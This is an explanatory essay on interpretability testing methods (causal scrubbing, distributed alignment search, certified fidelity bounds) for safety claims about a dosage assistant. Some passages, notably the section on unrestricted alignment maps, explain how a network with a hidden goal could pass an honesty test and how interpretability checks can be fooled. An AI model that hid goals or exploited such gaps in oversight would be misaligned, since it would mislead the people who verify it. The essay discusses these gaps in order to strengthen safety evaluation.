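Redwood Research first tried the procedure on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They scored each hypothesis on a scale where 100% is the trained model's loss, a measure of its error, and 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct answers. Two partial descriptions of the algorithm scored 88% and 84%, but combining them lowered the score to 72%. The loss at 72% was 1.22, more than twice the loss of about 0.57 that a model would get by ignoring the string and always giving a 26% chance of "balanced".

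The second experiment tested an explicit "only" claim about *induction heads*, components that help a model continue repeated text. After seeing "A B" and then "A" again, an induction head predicts "B". Under the first hypothesis about these heads in a two-layer model, two of their three kinds of input came only from the words themselves, with no contribution from the first attention layer. This hypothesis recovered 35% of the performance, so the exclusivity claim failed. The researchers then reached a better description, which recovered 86%, by allowing more information through, including contributions from that layer.

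A high score is weaker evidence than a low one, because false claims can also pass. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) gives small examples where the true mechanism is known. In one, a model receives two random bits, and the correct answer is 1 if they differ. The model returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The false claim is that its output depends only on the *second* bit, so causal scrubbing replaces the first bit at random. The model is still wrong half the time, so the claim gets a perfect score even though the output depends entirely on the first bit.

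This happens because the procedure improves some answers and worsens others, and these changes cancel out in the average. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs. For an exclusivity claim, I think it is better still to ignore the correct answers and compare each scrubbed output with the model's original output on the same input, because the two-routes equation requires them to match on every input. In this example, half of the outputs would change.

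Redwood Research list further ways for a false or incomplete claim to pass:

- Two features that always occur together in the data are indistinguishable, like the weight band and the dose about to be given.
- If no other prompt in the dataset has the same value of a variable, there is nothing to exchange.
- A model may have circuits that hold back a rule of thumb when it would give the wrong answer. On data where the rule always works, those circuits only do harm, so scrubbing them away can make up for performance lost elsewhere.

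A claim can also pass because it rules nothing out. If the tester declares every activation relevant, none are left to resample. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) treats this as a separate question. It takes six published circuits, which are small parts of a network said to carry out a task, and tests whether they preserve the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localized in them, and whether they are minimal.

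Whether a hypothesis is accepted can also depend on the method used to test it. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) compares causal scrubbing with the interchange approach of Geiger and colleagues and a third method. Each method accepted some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejected.

I think Scheurer and colleagues overstate their criticism that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two algorithms that give the same outputs, such as two ways of sorting a list. A commenter replied that if the readable graph breaks one sorting algorithm into steps and the network uses the other, the hypothesis would fail the test. The criticism does apply when the graph represents the whole sort as a single node. The commenter suggests treating a causal scrubbing score as a test of one prediction that a hypothesis makes,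 bearing in mind that false hypotheses can make true predictions.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the procedure, later commented on the Redwood Research post that its core contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the group to abandon that work within months. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy scale. Another commenter objected that there had been some follow-up, and that explanations of small networks doing modular arithmetic had held up quite well under a hand-written version of the test. If Shlegeris is right, exclusivity claims about large models will usually fail strict tests, and developers will have to say how much leftover influence they can tolerate.

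### Two older ways to say "does not depend on"

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* introduced *noninterference*, a definition of "no influence" for computer security. It applies when some users of a computer handle secrets and others must learn nothing about them. The secret users do not interfere with the others if, for every sequence of commands, the others would see the same thing if the secret users' commands were deleted and only the rest were run.

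For the hospital, the corresponding test is to change the name in the prompt. Redundant components can't mask the name's influence, because the change reaches every copy of the name the network makes. But noninterference requires an identifiable input to delete or replace. A hidden goal that training has built into the weights isn't in the prompt, so there would be no such input to change.

Many properties of a text are also hard to isolate. You can replace a name, but changing a request from polite to rude may affect every sentence. Victor Veitch and colleagues addressed such cases in 2021 with *counterfactual invariance*. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed if some property Z had had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

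f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Judging counterfactual invariance to Z requires an account of how Z affects the rest of the text, and invariance can fail even when an exclusivity claim is true. If Anna had been ten years older, she would have been heavier, so her prompt would have stated a higher weight and the assistant should have given a larger dose. So an assistant that correctly doses by weight alone is not counterfactually invariant to age. The exclusivity claim is still true, because it allows age to affect the dose *through* weight.

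We usually can't observe the text that would have existed if Z had been different, so Veitch and colleagues derived patterns that a counterfactually invariant model must show in ordinary data. Depending on how the data arose, the model's predictions must be statistically independent of Z, either overall or among examples with the same correct answer. The relevant pattern is necessary for invariance but not sufficient, so a model that satisfies it might still not be invariant.

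Both definitions concern the relation between inputs and outputs, so neither could distinguish the two equality circuits. They are most useful for ruling out the influence of something in the prompt. Claims about something inside the network need the remainder test.

### Intentions and norms

Some safety claims use words that a causal model can't define by itself. Suppose the assistant gives a child too much of the drug. It might have confused pounds with kilograms, or it might have been *trying* to harm the child. A model containing only weight, name and dose could describe both cases identically. To distinguish them, we would have to add variables, such as what the assistant predicts the dose will do, and say how its answer would change if that prediction changed. A tester can't look for trying, pretending or having a goal until someone decides which of these patterns count as each.

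A successful test could show that the assistant follows the pharmacists' table, but not that 100 mg is the right dose for a light patient. Nor can a test settle what counts as improper in a claim like "nothing *improper* influences the answer". For example, the patient's name should affect the greeting but not the dose. An exclusivity claim can record such judgements by listing the permitted influences for each output, but the hospital still has to justify the list on medical and ethical grounds.

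## Choosing where in the network the variables are

The tests so far assumed that the alignment map was already known. A person could work it out from the wiring of the small equality network, but nobody can do that with a language model. The dosage claim allows eight directions in layer 15, and the tester has to find them among thousands. The usual method is to search for directions that make the claim hold. The search needs limits, because with enough freedom it succeeds whatever the network is doing.

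### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS). It replaced brute-force search with gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small adjustments, each of which reduces an error. Suppose layer 15 of the hospital's assistant has 4,096 activations at the prompt's last token. To look for the weight band there, the tester takes these steps:

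1. Fix the size of the part, here eight directions.
2. Start with a random orthogonal matrix, a change of coordinates that can rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch them. The first eight of the 4,096 new coordinates are the candidate for the weight band.
3. Draw a base and a source prompt, say Anna at 15 kg and Robert at 50 kg, and interchange the weight band in the high-level model. The result, 400 mg, is the training target.
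4. Run the assistant on both prompts as far as layer 15 and convert both sets of activations to the new coordinates. Overwrite Anna's first eight coordinates with Robert's, convert back, and run the remaining layers.
5. See how much probability the assistant now gives to "400". Adjust the matrix slightly to raise it, leaving the assistant's own weights alone.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for many pairs. Then freeze the matrix and calculate IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

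Muratore and Mathis write the swap in step 4 as one formula. If the rows of a matrix A are the eight directions, the new activations are

h′ = AᵀA · h(source) + (I − AᵀA) · h(base).

AᵀA keeps the part of the activations that lies along the eight directions, and I − AᵀA keeps the rest. Training minimises the average −log p(target answer) over the pairs.

The two-neuron model from the first section, which stores its inputs rotated by 20 degrees, shows why small adjustments can find the right rotation. For the pair worked out there, a rotation that is off by δ degrees makes the two recovered values add up to 1 + cos(2δ) instead of 2. The sum is 1.77 with no rotation, 1.94 with a rotation of 10 degrees and 2 with the correct rotation of 20 degrees, so each small turn toward 20 degrees brings the sum closer to 2.

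With DAS, the tester has to try different subspace sizes by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns the size. It uses a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each coordinate comes from the source. Learning the size saves work, but it also gives the search one more thing to adjust to raise the score.

These steps train only on the answer, so they don't check what the eight coordinates contain. In the original DAS experiments, the search found a perfect alignment for a variable that records whether one word entails another (as "poodle" entails "dog"), but the researchers could break that representation down into parts that encoded the identities of the words. Similarly, eight coordinates that appear to encode "weight band" might hold the exact weight, or several words of the prompt.

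### With unrestricted maps, every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if step 2 allows any one-to-one change of coordinates within each layer, however convoluted. Take any algorithm that solves a task, written as a high-level model. They proved that it abstracts any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, perhaps an infinite one. This is true of text and of digital images.
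2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer. The paper proves that this holds with probability 1 for transformers with random initial weights, if the numbers have unlimited precision.
3. From every layer, each possible answer is reachable. Some pattern of activations there makes the network prefer that answer to all others.
4. The network is big enough. Its neurons can match the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
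5. The network solves the task.

The abstraction covers interchange interventions, including those whose values come from runs with earlier interventions. The network and the algorithm agree perfectly on all of them.

The proof relies on there being far more possible activation patterns than prompts. For one layer with two new coordinates, one for the weight band and one left over, we first give every prompt its own code number and write that number in both coordinates. Anna's prompt becomes (0.17, 0.17) and Robert's becomes (0.52, 0.52). The weight-band coordinate now identifies the entire prompt, so a lookup table can translate it into "light" or "heavy".

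We next assign activations to the mixtures. Interchanging the weight band in Anna's run gives (0.52, 0.17). No prompt produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it stands for. The pair identifies both prompts, so we can work out that the high-level model would answer 400 mg. We therefore pick an unused pattern of activations from which the assistant goes on to write "400". The third assumption guarantees that such a pattern exists, and because networks are continuous, there are infinitely many others close to it, so every mixture can have its own. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

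The alignment map itself determines what the dose should be after the intervention and supplies activations that produce it, so the result doesn't depend on how the assistant normally calculates doses.

If any map is allowed, a network with a hidden goal can pass a test for honesty. Suppose that in one high-level model a chatbot works out the true answer and writes it, and in another it works out which answer best serves a hidden goal and writes that. If the true answer best serves the goal on every input that the claim covers, the two high-level models give the same outputs on those inputs. An honest network and a network with the hidden goal also give those outputs. By the theorem, each high-level model then abstracts both networks. A developer who may use any map could therefore report a perfect IIA for the honest high-level model in the network with the hidden goal.

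Testing the unmapped remainder would not obviously help. The proof never intervenes on it, but the same trick seems to work there. Scrambling the remainder's coordinates creates more unused mixtures, and the map could send those to activations that leave the answer unchanged.

Real computers store numbers with finite precision, so the proof does not strictly apply to them. But a test uses a finite number of prompts, and a layer with thousands of activations can represent a great many codes.

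### What happens in trained and untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps. They compared maps that select individual neurons, the orthogonal maps used in ordinary DAS, and non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks, whose complexity they could vary.

The equality-task experiment used a three-layer network with more than 99% accuracy. With orthogonal maps, IIA dropped substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. A tester might conclude that the network has finished using the two comparisons by that layer. With non-linear maps, however, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. When the search was repeated on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80%.

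The second task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The high-level model has one inner variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers looked for it in Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers also published versions from throughout training. For the version with 410 million parameters, which starts to learn the task around training step 3,000, the results were:

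| Alignment map | IIA before training | IIA later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal (linear) | Low | Rises roughly with the model's own performance and is close to perfect only at the end |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Below perfect | Eventually perfect |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Close to perfect | Close to perfect, apart from a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Close to perfect | Close to perfect throughout |

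Non-linear maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learn the task, so the maps must have supplied at least part of the skill. The theorem does not cover these models, because its fifth assumption requires a network that solves the task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that linear maps may also partly learn the task, because their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy. An IIA above the network's ordinary accuracy is therefore a warning sign that the map may be doing this.

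### Replies to the theorem

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. In a further experiment on indirect object identification, IIA fell to a low level when the test prompts used different names from the training prompts. Yet their other learned maps did well on held-out pairs of the usual kind. Step 6 of DAS is therefore too weak a check if the held-out pairs resemble the training pairs.

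Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, accept the theorem and still allow any map in their basic definition of implementing an algorithm. Even a contrived map gives an experimenter full control, in principle, over the variables it defines. But they deny that every implementation *explains* a system's behaviour. A good explanation predicts how the system will behave on untried inputs, and a map can support such predictions only if it follows the way the system encodes information. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

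By their basic definition, the network with the hidden goal does implement the honest algorithm. They can reply that this is true but doesn't explain much. A safety case needs an explanatory claim because it relies on the model behaving well in untested situations. Generalisation is hardest to check on the inputs that matter most, those where honesty and the hidden goal lead to different answers. These inputs would expose a bad map, but the tester may not have any.

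Sutter and colleagues tested three algorithms on the equality task and were able to learn non-linear maps for the two that compare shapes. They couldn't for the third, which copies the first input and then computes the answer in one step. Its IIA stayed at about 50% for every family of maps, which they blame on the limited capacity of their reversible networks. Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn the maps even with multi-layered reversible networks, but that is true only of the third algorithm.

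Another reply is to restrict the maps to linear ones. This relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks encode information in linear subspaces. Researchers also assume this when they look for a "harmfulness direction". Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. But some small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences did encode variables non-linearly, storing each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length.

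The boundary between linear and non-linear encoding is not always clear. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as evidence of non-linear encoding and Geiger and colleagues describe as a linear feature with several dimensions. Geiger and colleagues' description is more useful for an interchange test, because the whole circle lies in a two-dimensional subspace that a linear map can swap.

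Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the hypothesis for the feature being studied. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had the same problem with probes, because a complex probe can memorise labels that the network never uses. They never resolved it, but two of their remedies also apply to alignment maps.

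One control measures what the map can do by itself. The tester fits the same family of maps to an untrained copy of the network. If IIA is just as high there, the score provides no evidence about what the network learned. In the Pythia experiment, the eight-layer map would fail this control and the linear map would pass. The control can't distinguish an honest trained network from one with a hidden goal, because training shaped both. Distinguishing them requires fitting the same family of maps to a rival high-level model.

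The other remedy is to report accuracy at several levels of complexity of the map, instead of one score. Close to perfect accuracy with a linear map is a very different finding from close to perfect accuracy that requires eight non-linear layers.

### How linear maps can mislead

Linear maps rule out the construction in the proof, but they don't guarantee that the search finds the right variable. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which a linear map can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the tester wants, and reports finding such "parasites" in experiments. More expressive maps increase the risk, to the point where the gender of a sentence's subject can appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Finding a parasite doesn't prove that the real variable is absent, since the network might encode it non-linearly. The paper therefore still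 recommends expressive maps when simple ones fail, which makes the controls more important.

The interpretability illusions of Makelov and colleagues, in which a swap works through a route the network doesn't normally use, are a related problem. Three neurons are enough to produce one. Let x be 0 or 1. Neurons 1 and 2 both copy x, neuron 3 is always 0, and the output is neuron 1 plus twice neuron 3. In an ordinary run the output equals x, and neuron 1 does all the work. Now interchange the direction that points equally along neurons 2 and 3:

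| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source, x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Base, with the direction from the source | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Base, with only neuron 1 from the source | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third row agrees with the high-level prediction, and so does the reverse swap, which gives 0. This direction therefore has perfect IIA for x, even though it combines a neuron that has no effect with one that never varies.

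The 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues argued that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a map, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the original paper. Someone who only wants to control the output could use the direction in the table without being misled. But a safety claim about what the answer depends on in ordinary use would be wrong if it named this direction, because neuron 3 is always 0 then.

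Two checks would catch this error. The first is to test parts of the remainder separately. Exchanging the whole remainder gives the result the false claim predicts, but exchanging neuron 1 alone changes the output, as the last row shows. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as a test of the hypothesis that activations split into one subspace for each variable and an "extra" subspace with no effect on behaviour. In this example, the extra subspace contains neuron 1, so the hypothesis is false despite the perfect score.

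The second check is whether the intervention pushes activations outside their normal range. Interchange interventions take their values from real runs, but the combination may be one that no input produces, as with the 0.5 in neuron 3. The proof of the theorem depends entirely on such combinations. Muratore and Mathis note that with a linear map, the edit has a definite size that a tester can compare with the changes interchange interventions usually cause. For the dosage claim, the tester can make a more direct comparison. Replacing Anna's weight band with Robert's should produce activations that resemble those from a real prompt about an Anna who weighs 50 kg, but no such prompt is available for "the same model without its hidden goal".

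### When several alignments fit

The three-neuron example has at least two perfect alignments for x, because interchanging neuron 1 also works. Maxime Méloux and colleagues study this kind of non-uniqueness in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which calls the DAS approach "what-then-where" because the tester first chooses an algorithm and then looks for its variables. According to Sutter and colleagues, the paper showed that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of it. So a 99% score for the honest model is evidence against a rival only if the tester has tried the rival and it scored lower.

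Some differences between alignments are harmless. If two testers find the same eight-dimensional subspace but choose different axes within it, they agree about the weight band, because exchanging the whole subspace has the same effect either way. Call a group of coordinates that together carry one high-level variable a *block*. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) proved that any reversible change within a block, including a non-linear one, preserves every constructive abstraction built on a given set of blocks. So does moving coordinates to new positions while keeping track of which block they belong to. Any other reversible change, unless it is a combination of these two, breaks at least one such abstraction.

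Their counterexample has two blocks of one bit each, x1 and x2. It replaces x1 with y1, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 otherwise, and keeps y2 = x2. Setting x1 to 0 is an ordinary intervention in the original coordinates, but in the new ones it copies y2 into y1, so y1 gets a value that depends on the run rather than a fixed one. The relabelling that disguised the idle equality circuit in the first section mixed two variables in a similar way.

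The result shows that non-linearity does no harm as long as it stays inside a block. A map that mixes blocks can cause problems, though it may still preserve a particular abstraction if the mixed-in values happen to cancel. The codes in Sutter and colleagues' proof mix blocks to an extreme degree. In a small experiment on artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues also transferred interventions between independently trained models and approximately preserved the intended effects. But their theorem assumes blocks that already support an abstraction, so a tester can't use it to check whether DAS has found the right eight directions.

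### A checklist for choosing a map

- **Set the limits first.** Before seeing any scores, write down the layers, token positions, number of directions and family of maps. If the search chooses any of these, report every option it could have chosen.
- **Start small and linear.** Increase the size or complexity one step at a time, and report IIA at each step.
- **Compare IIA with ordinary accuracy.** If the network does better under intervention than it does by itself, assume that the map is doing part of the task.
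- **Fit the same family to an untrained copy.** The gap between the two scores is a better guide than the higher score.
- **Fit it to rival high-level models too.** Choose rivals that give the same ordinary outputs, such as "dose by age" on prompts where age and weight agree. List every rival that scores about as well as a hypothesis the evidence can't exclude.
- **Hold out whole kinds of input.** For the dosage claim, that means names, units and phrasings that never appeared while the tester was fitting the map.
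- **Look at the activations after the swap.** Compare them with those from real prompts that have the same combination of values, wherever someone can write such prompts.
- **Exchange parts of the remainder.** A change in the answer shows that the map has missed something.
- **Repeat the search from several random starts.** Compare whole subspaces, not individual directions. If they differ, test each one and report all the results.

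If only a complex non-linear map passes, the tester has a hypothesis about where the variable is. That hypothesis shouldn't support a safety claim until the same map, without further fitting, has correctly predicted the results of interventions on new kinds of input.

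## Running the test and turning its score into a bound

Suppose the tester has fixed an alignment map for the weight band W and interchanged W in 5,000 new pairs of prompts. The assistant gave the predicted dose in 4,970 of them, or 99.4%, which is above the developer's promised minimum of 99%. But a different 5,000 pairs would have produced a slightly different score, so the tester needs to know how far 99.4% might be from the true rate.

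Certified Interventional Fidelity, the method that Asiaee proposes, begins by defining the true rate. Let D be the input distribution, the rule for drawing base prompts, and Π the intervention distribution. If Y(X, I) is the score, between 0 and 1, for input X under intervention I, the quantity to estimate is

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π.

θ is the average score over all the tests that the two rules could produce. For the dosage claim, Y is 1 if the doses agree and 0 if they don't, so θ is the IIA that an unlimited number of tests would give.

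### From a score to an interval

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits how far the average of n independent tests is likely to be from θ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance is no more than

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With 5,000 tests the half-width is 0.019, so the true rate could be as low as 97.5%, and the result doesn't support the developer's claim. A half-width of at most ε requires n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tests. For a half-width of 0.01, that is 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,445 tests, and halving the half-width takes four times as many.

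Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that scores lie between 0 and 1, so it gives a wider interval than necessary when nearly every test agrees. If every score is either 0 or 1, the tester can use an exact binomial interval, which is calculated directly from the probability of seeing so few disagreements. For 30 disagreements in 5,000 tests, this interval runs from about 99.1% to 99.6%, so the same results support the claim. The tester should choose the type of interval before seeing the results.

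Both intervals assume independent tests. Testing all 39,800 ordered pairs of 200 prompts would violate that assumption, because each prompt appears in 398 pairs and one odd prompt could affect all 398 results. The intervals would then be far too narrow.

They also assume that the tester didn't select the claim for its score. Someone who tries 20 alignment maps and reports the best one will tend to report a map whose score was raised by luck. A simple correction divides δ by 20, which raises the number of tests per map needed for a half-width of 0.01 from 18,445 to 33,423. Testing only the chosen map on new pairs avoids the problem.

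### Watching the results and stopping early

A tester who recalculates the interval every 100 tests, and stops as soon as the interval is entirely above 99%, has many chances to stop during a lucky streak. The usual 95% guarantee applies only to a single interval, calculated after a number of tests fixed in advance.

A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after every test, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true rate, so the tester can stop at any time. One way to construct it is to allow an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) at test n, with δ = 0.05, because these probabilities add up to δ over all n. This method needs many tests, about 139,000 for a half-width of 0.01.

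Asiaee's more efficient alternative uses betting. For each possible value of the true disagreement rate, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the tester can rule out the value if the gambler reaches $20.

For a disagreement rate of 10%, the largest bet that Asiaee allows multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05 after an agreement and by 0.55 after a disagreement, which averages to 1 if the rate really is 10%. After 62 agreements in a row, the gambler has more than $20. In Asiaee's experiments, where the bets start at zero and grow, a perfect explanation needed 64 tests to establish at least 90% agreement, compared with 889 for the Hoeffding version.

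Asiaee checked the guarantee with 500 simulated runs in which the tester looked at the interval every ten tests and stopped once it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true rate in 96.6% of the runs.

### Hunting for failures without distorting the score

After a few failures, a tester will want to try more interventions like the ones that failed. A plain average would then include too many difficult cases and underestimate the true rate. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result.

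Suppose 1% of the interventions in Π use a source patient whose weight is very close to a cutoff between bands, and the tester suspects these interventions. The tester draws 70% of the interventions from Π as before and the other 30% only from the suspicious ones, which then make up 30.7% of all tests. Each result from a suspicious intervention is weighted by 0.01/0.307, or about 0.03, and each other result by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The weighted average is still an unbiased estimate of θ.

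It is less clear whether this saves time. Asiaee compared a sampler that learned from past failures with ordinary random sampling, using five runs of each. The learning sampler took a median of 118 tests to show that one explanation's fidelity was below 0.70, and 3,800 to show that another's was at least 0.90. Random sampling took 88 and 1,217. But the first explanation's fidelity was only about 0.55, so random sampling could easily find failures. The comparison doesn't measure how well the learning sampler finds rare ones.

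### Experiments on digits and on GPT-2

Asiaee tested the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. The network's second hidden layer has 512 units. Each proposed explanation was a reduced network that deleted or merged some of these units. A test took two images, swapped each remaining unit's value with probability p, and checked whether the original and reduced networks then predicted the same digit. With 256 units left, the results were:

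| Method of reduction | Fidelity, p = 0.5 | Fidelity, p = 0.1 | Tests to certify at least 0.90, p = 0.1 (betting / Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the most variable units | 0.689 | 0.990 | 64 / 1,141 |
| Merge units | 0.559 | 0.984 | 93 / 1,219 |
| Keep random units | 0.521 | 0.954 | 249 / 3,549 |

At p = 0.5, no reduced network reached 0.90. The two columns describe the same explanations under different tests. With p = 0.1, a test swaps about 26 of the 256 units and has practically no chance of swapping half of them. With p = 0.5, it swaps about 128. An explanation can therefore hold for slight mixtures of two images and fail for half-and-half mixtures.

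The same arithmetic applies to a high-level model with two variables. With p = 0.1, 81% of the tests swap neither variable, 18% swap one and 1% swap both. A claim that failed every time both variables were swapped could still score 0.99. With p = 0.5, it could score no more than 0.75. A certificate therefore needs to state p as well as the threshold.

The other experiment used GPT-2 Small and indirect object identification, the two-name task from the Pythia experiment. Asiaee ran the model on corrupted prompts, restored the activations of a few attention heads from the clean run, and measured how much of the original preference for the right name came back. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered between 96% and 97% on average. For the 13-head circuit, the betting version needed 357 tests to certify an average of at least 95%, while the Hoeffding version had not certified it after 2,000. An average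 recovery of 95% is still compatible with no recovery on one prompt in 20.

### Rare failures

If the assistant fails once in every 10,000 tests on average, 1,000 tests will show no failures with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90. Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, because 0.9999ⁿ must be at most 0.05. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free tests needed is 3 divided by the failure rate to be bounded. If one test fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000. The Hoeffding interval is impractical here, since a half-width of 0.0001 would take about 184 million tests.

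The dosage claim sets a 99% threshold for each of three kinds of intervention. If the tester divides the 5% error probability equally among them, 408 tests of each kind without a disagreement are enough to support all three thresholds. But under the claim, the assistant must also *never* give more than double the predicted dose, which no sample can establish. Thirty thousand tests without such an overdose would show only that it probably happens less than once in 10,000 tests.

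The number of tests needed also depends on how close the true agreement is to the threshold. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, prove that any valid procedure that is sure to eventually confirm a true claim needs at least ln(1/α)/D* tests on average. α is the permitted error probability, and D* is the average information each test gives against the closest alternative that would make the claim false. For a 99% threshold and α = 0.05, the minimum is about 445 tests if the true agreement is 99.9%, about 1,940 if it is 99.5%, and about 57,000 if it is 99.1%.

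If the permitted tests would give the same results for the claimed mechanism and for one that falsifies the claim, D* is zero and no number of tests can distinguish the two. Asiaee's method has the same limit, as the paper acknowledges, because it estimates a score precisely without showing that the score measures the right thing.

He and colleagues applied their theory to claims about which attention heads carry an answer in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They certified 220 of 223 claims, usually within the resource range they had registered in advance. However, certifying that at most three heads are enough does not certify an exclusivity claim.

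### What the average hides

The dosage claim covers 500 names. If all the names were equally common, an assistant that failed on every request about Timmy, and on no others, would score about 99.8%. Certifying 99% for each name separately, with 95% confidence overall, would take 917 tests per name without a failure, or about 458,500 in total. Even then, the separate bounds would cover only the groups that the tester thought to separate.

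An average also depends on the test inputs resembling the ones the assistant will receive. If no input is more than five times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most five times the rate in the test. The test gives no bound for inputs that its distribution leaves out entirely, which can include requests from someone deliberately looking for failures.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, offer stricter ways to measure error. They use a distance between high-level states, chosen to suit the application, to compare the two sides of the two-routes equation. In the strictest version, the error is the largest distance over all permitted inputs and interventions, using the best available translation of the inputs. If this error is at most α, the high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction, and if α = 0, the abstraction is exact.

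Suppose an assistant's only mistake is to give 1,000 mg instead of 100 mg in one of every 50 runs where the tester sets W to "light". The three bands are equally common in the test.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Interchange intervention accuracy | 99.3% |
| Average error over all tests | 6 mg |
| Average error for the worst high-level intervention | 18 mg |
| Chance of an error of at least 100 mg for the worst high-level intervention | 2% |
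| Largest error | 900 mg |

Beckers and colleagues cover the last three rows. The third averages over inputs and over the different ways of carrying out the same high-level intervention, since the activations for "light" can come from any light patient. They justify this with the example of setting a room to 70°F, which nobody takes to include superheating one corner and freezing the rest. But they take the maximum over high-level interventions, so good results for medium and heavy patients can't offset bad results for light ones.

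*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) objects that these measures depend on an arbitrary choice of distance, which nobody can make before choosing the high-level variables. It proposes a measure from information theory instead, which is reasonable for someone searching for a good high-level model without knowing its purpose. The hospital knows the purpose, so a tenfold overdose should count for more than a small rounding error. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) keeps a distance but combines the errors over a stated set of plausible environments and interventions, which suits a claim that covers only certain prompts.

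Errors can also grow between levels. Suppose a developer finds an exact abstraction of a simplified copy of a network and shows that the copy's activations are always close to the original's. Beckers and colleagues prove that the abstraction's error on the original network can be larger than the gap between the activations, by a factor that depends on how sharply the high-level variables change. For example, if the copy represents a 19.9 kg patient as weighing 20.1 kg, the predicted dose jumps from 100 mg to 200 mg.

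### Finding the inputs on which a claim holds

A score of 80% might mean that a high-level model is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is exactly right on most inputs and useless on the rest. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a way to tell these cases apart. They call two inputs *interchange-consistent* if swapping each high-level variable between them, in both directions, gives the result the high-level model predicts. They then draw a graph with a point for each input and a line between every consistent pair. If every pair of points in a group is joined by a line, the abstraction holds exactly for swaps within that group.

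Finding the largest such group is computationally hard, and a single failed swap can break up an otherwise good group. Li and colleagues therefore look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are consistent.

They first trained GPT-2 Small to work out "(A and B) or C" from comparisons between words. They then searched for the final answer at a token position before the output and found an alignment with an IIA of about 0.78. The method showed that this alignment worked mainly when "A and B" was false, in which case the answer is C. This suggested adding "A and B" as a separate variable, and repeating the process recovered the whole formula.

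In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and asked about one of them. They hypothesized that the model retrieves the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of the pairs were consistent with this hypothesis, but it worked well for the first three statements and the last one. They then trained a classifier on the model's activations to separate new prompts where the hypothesis works well from those where it doesn't. IIA on the prompts the classifier accepted was 98%.

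The method can also produce misleadingly high scores. In a third example, an alignment in Llama-3.1-8B for the language spoken in a city had an IIA of 14.3%, yet the method found groups where it was around 98%. These groups consisted almost entirely of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities, so most swaps were between cities with the same language and were uninformative. A tester should check that the high-level variable varies within a group before relying on that group's score.

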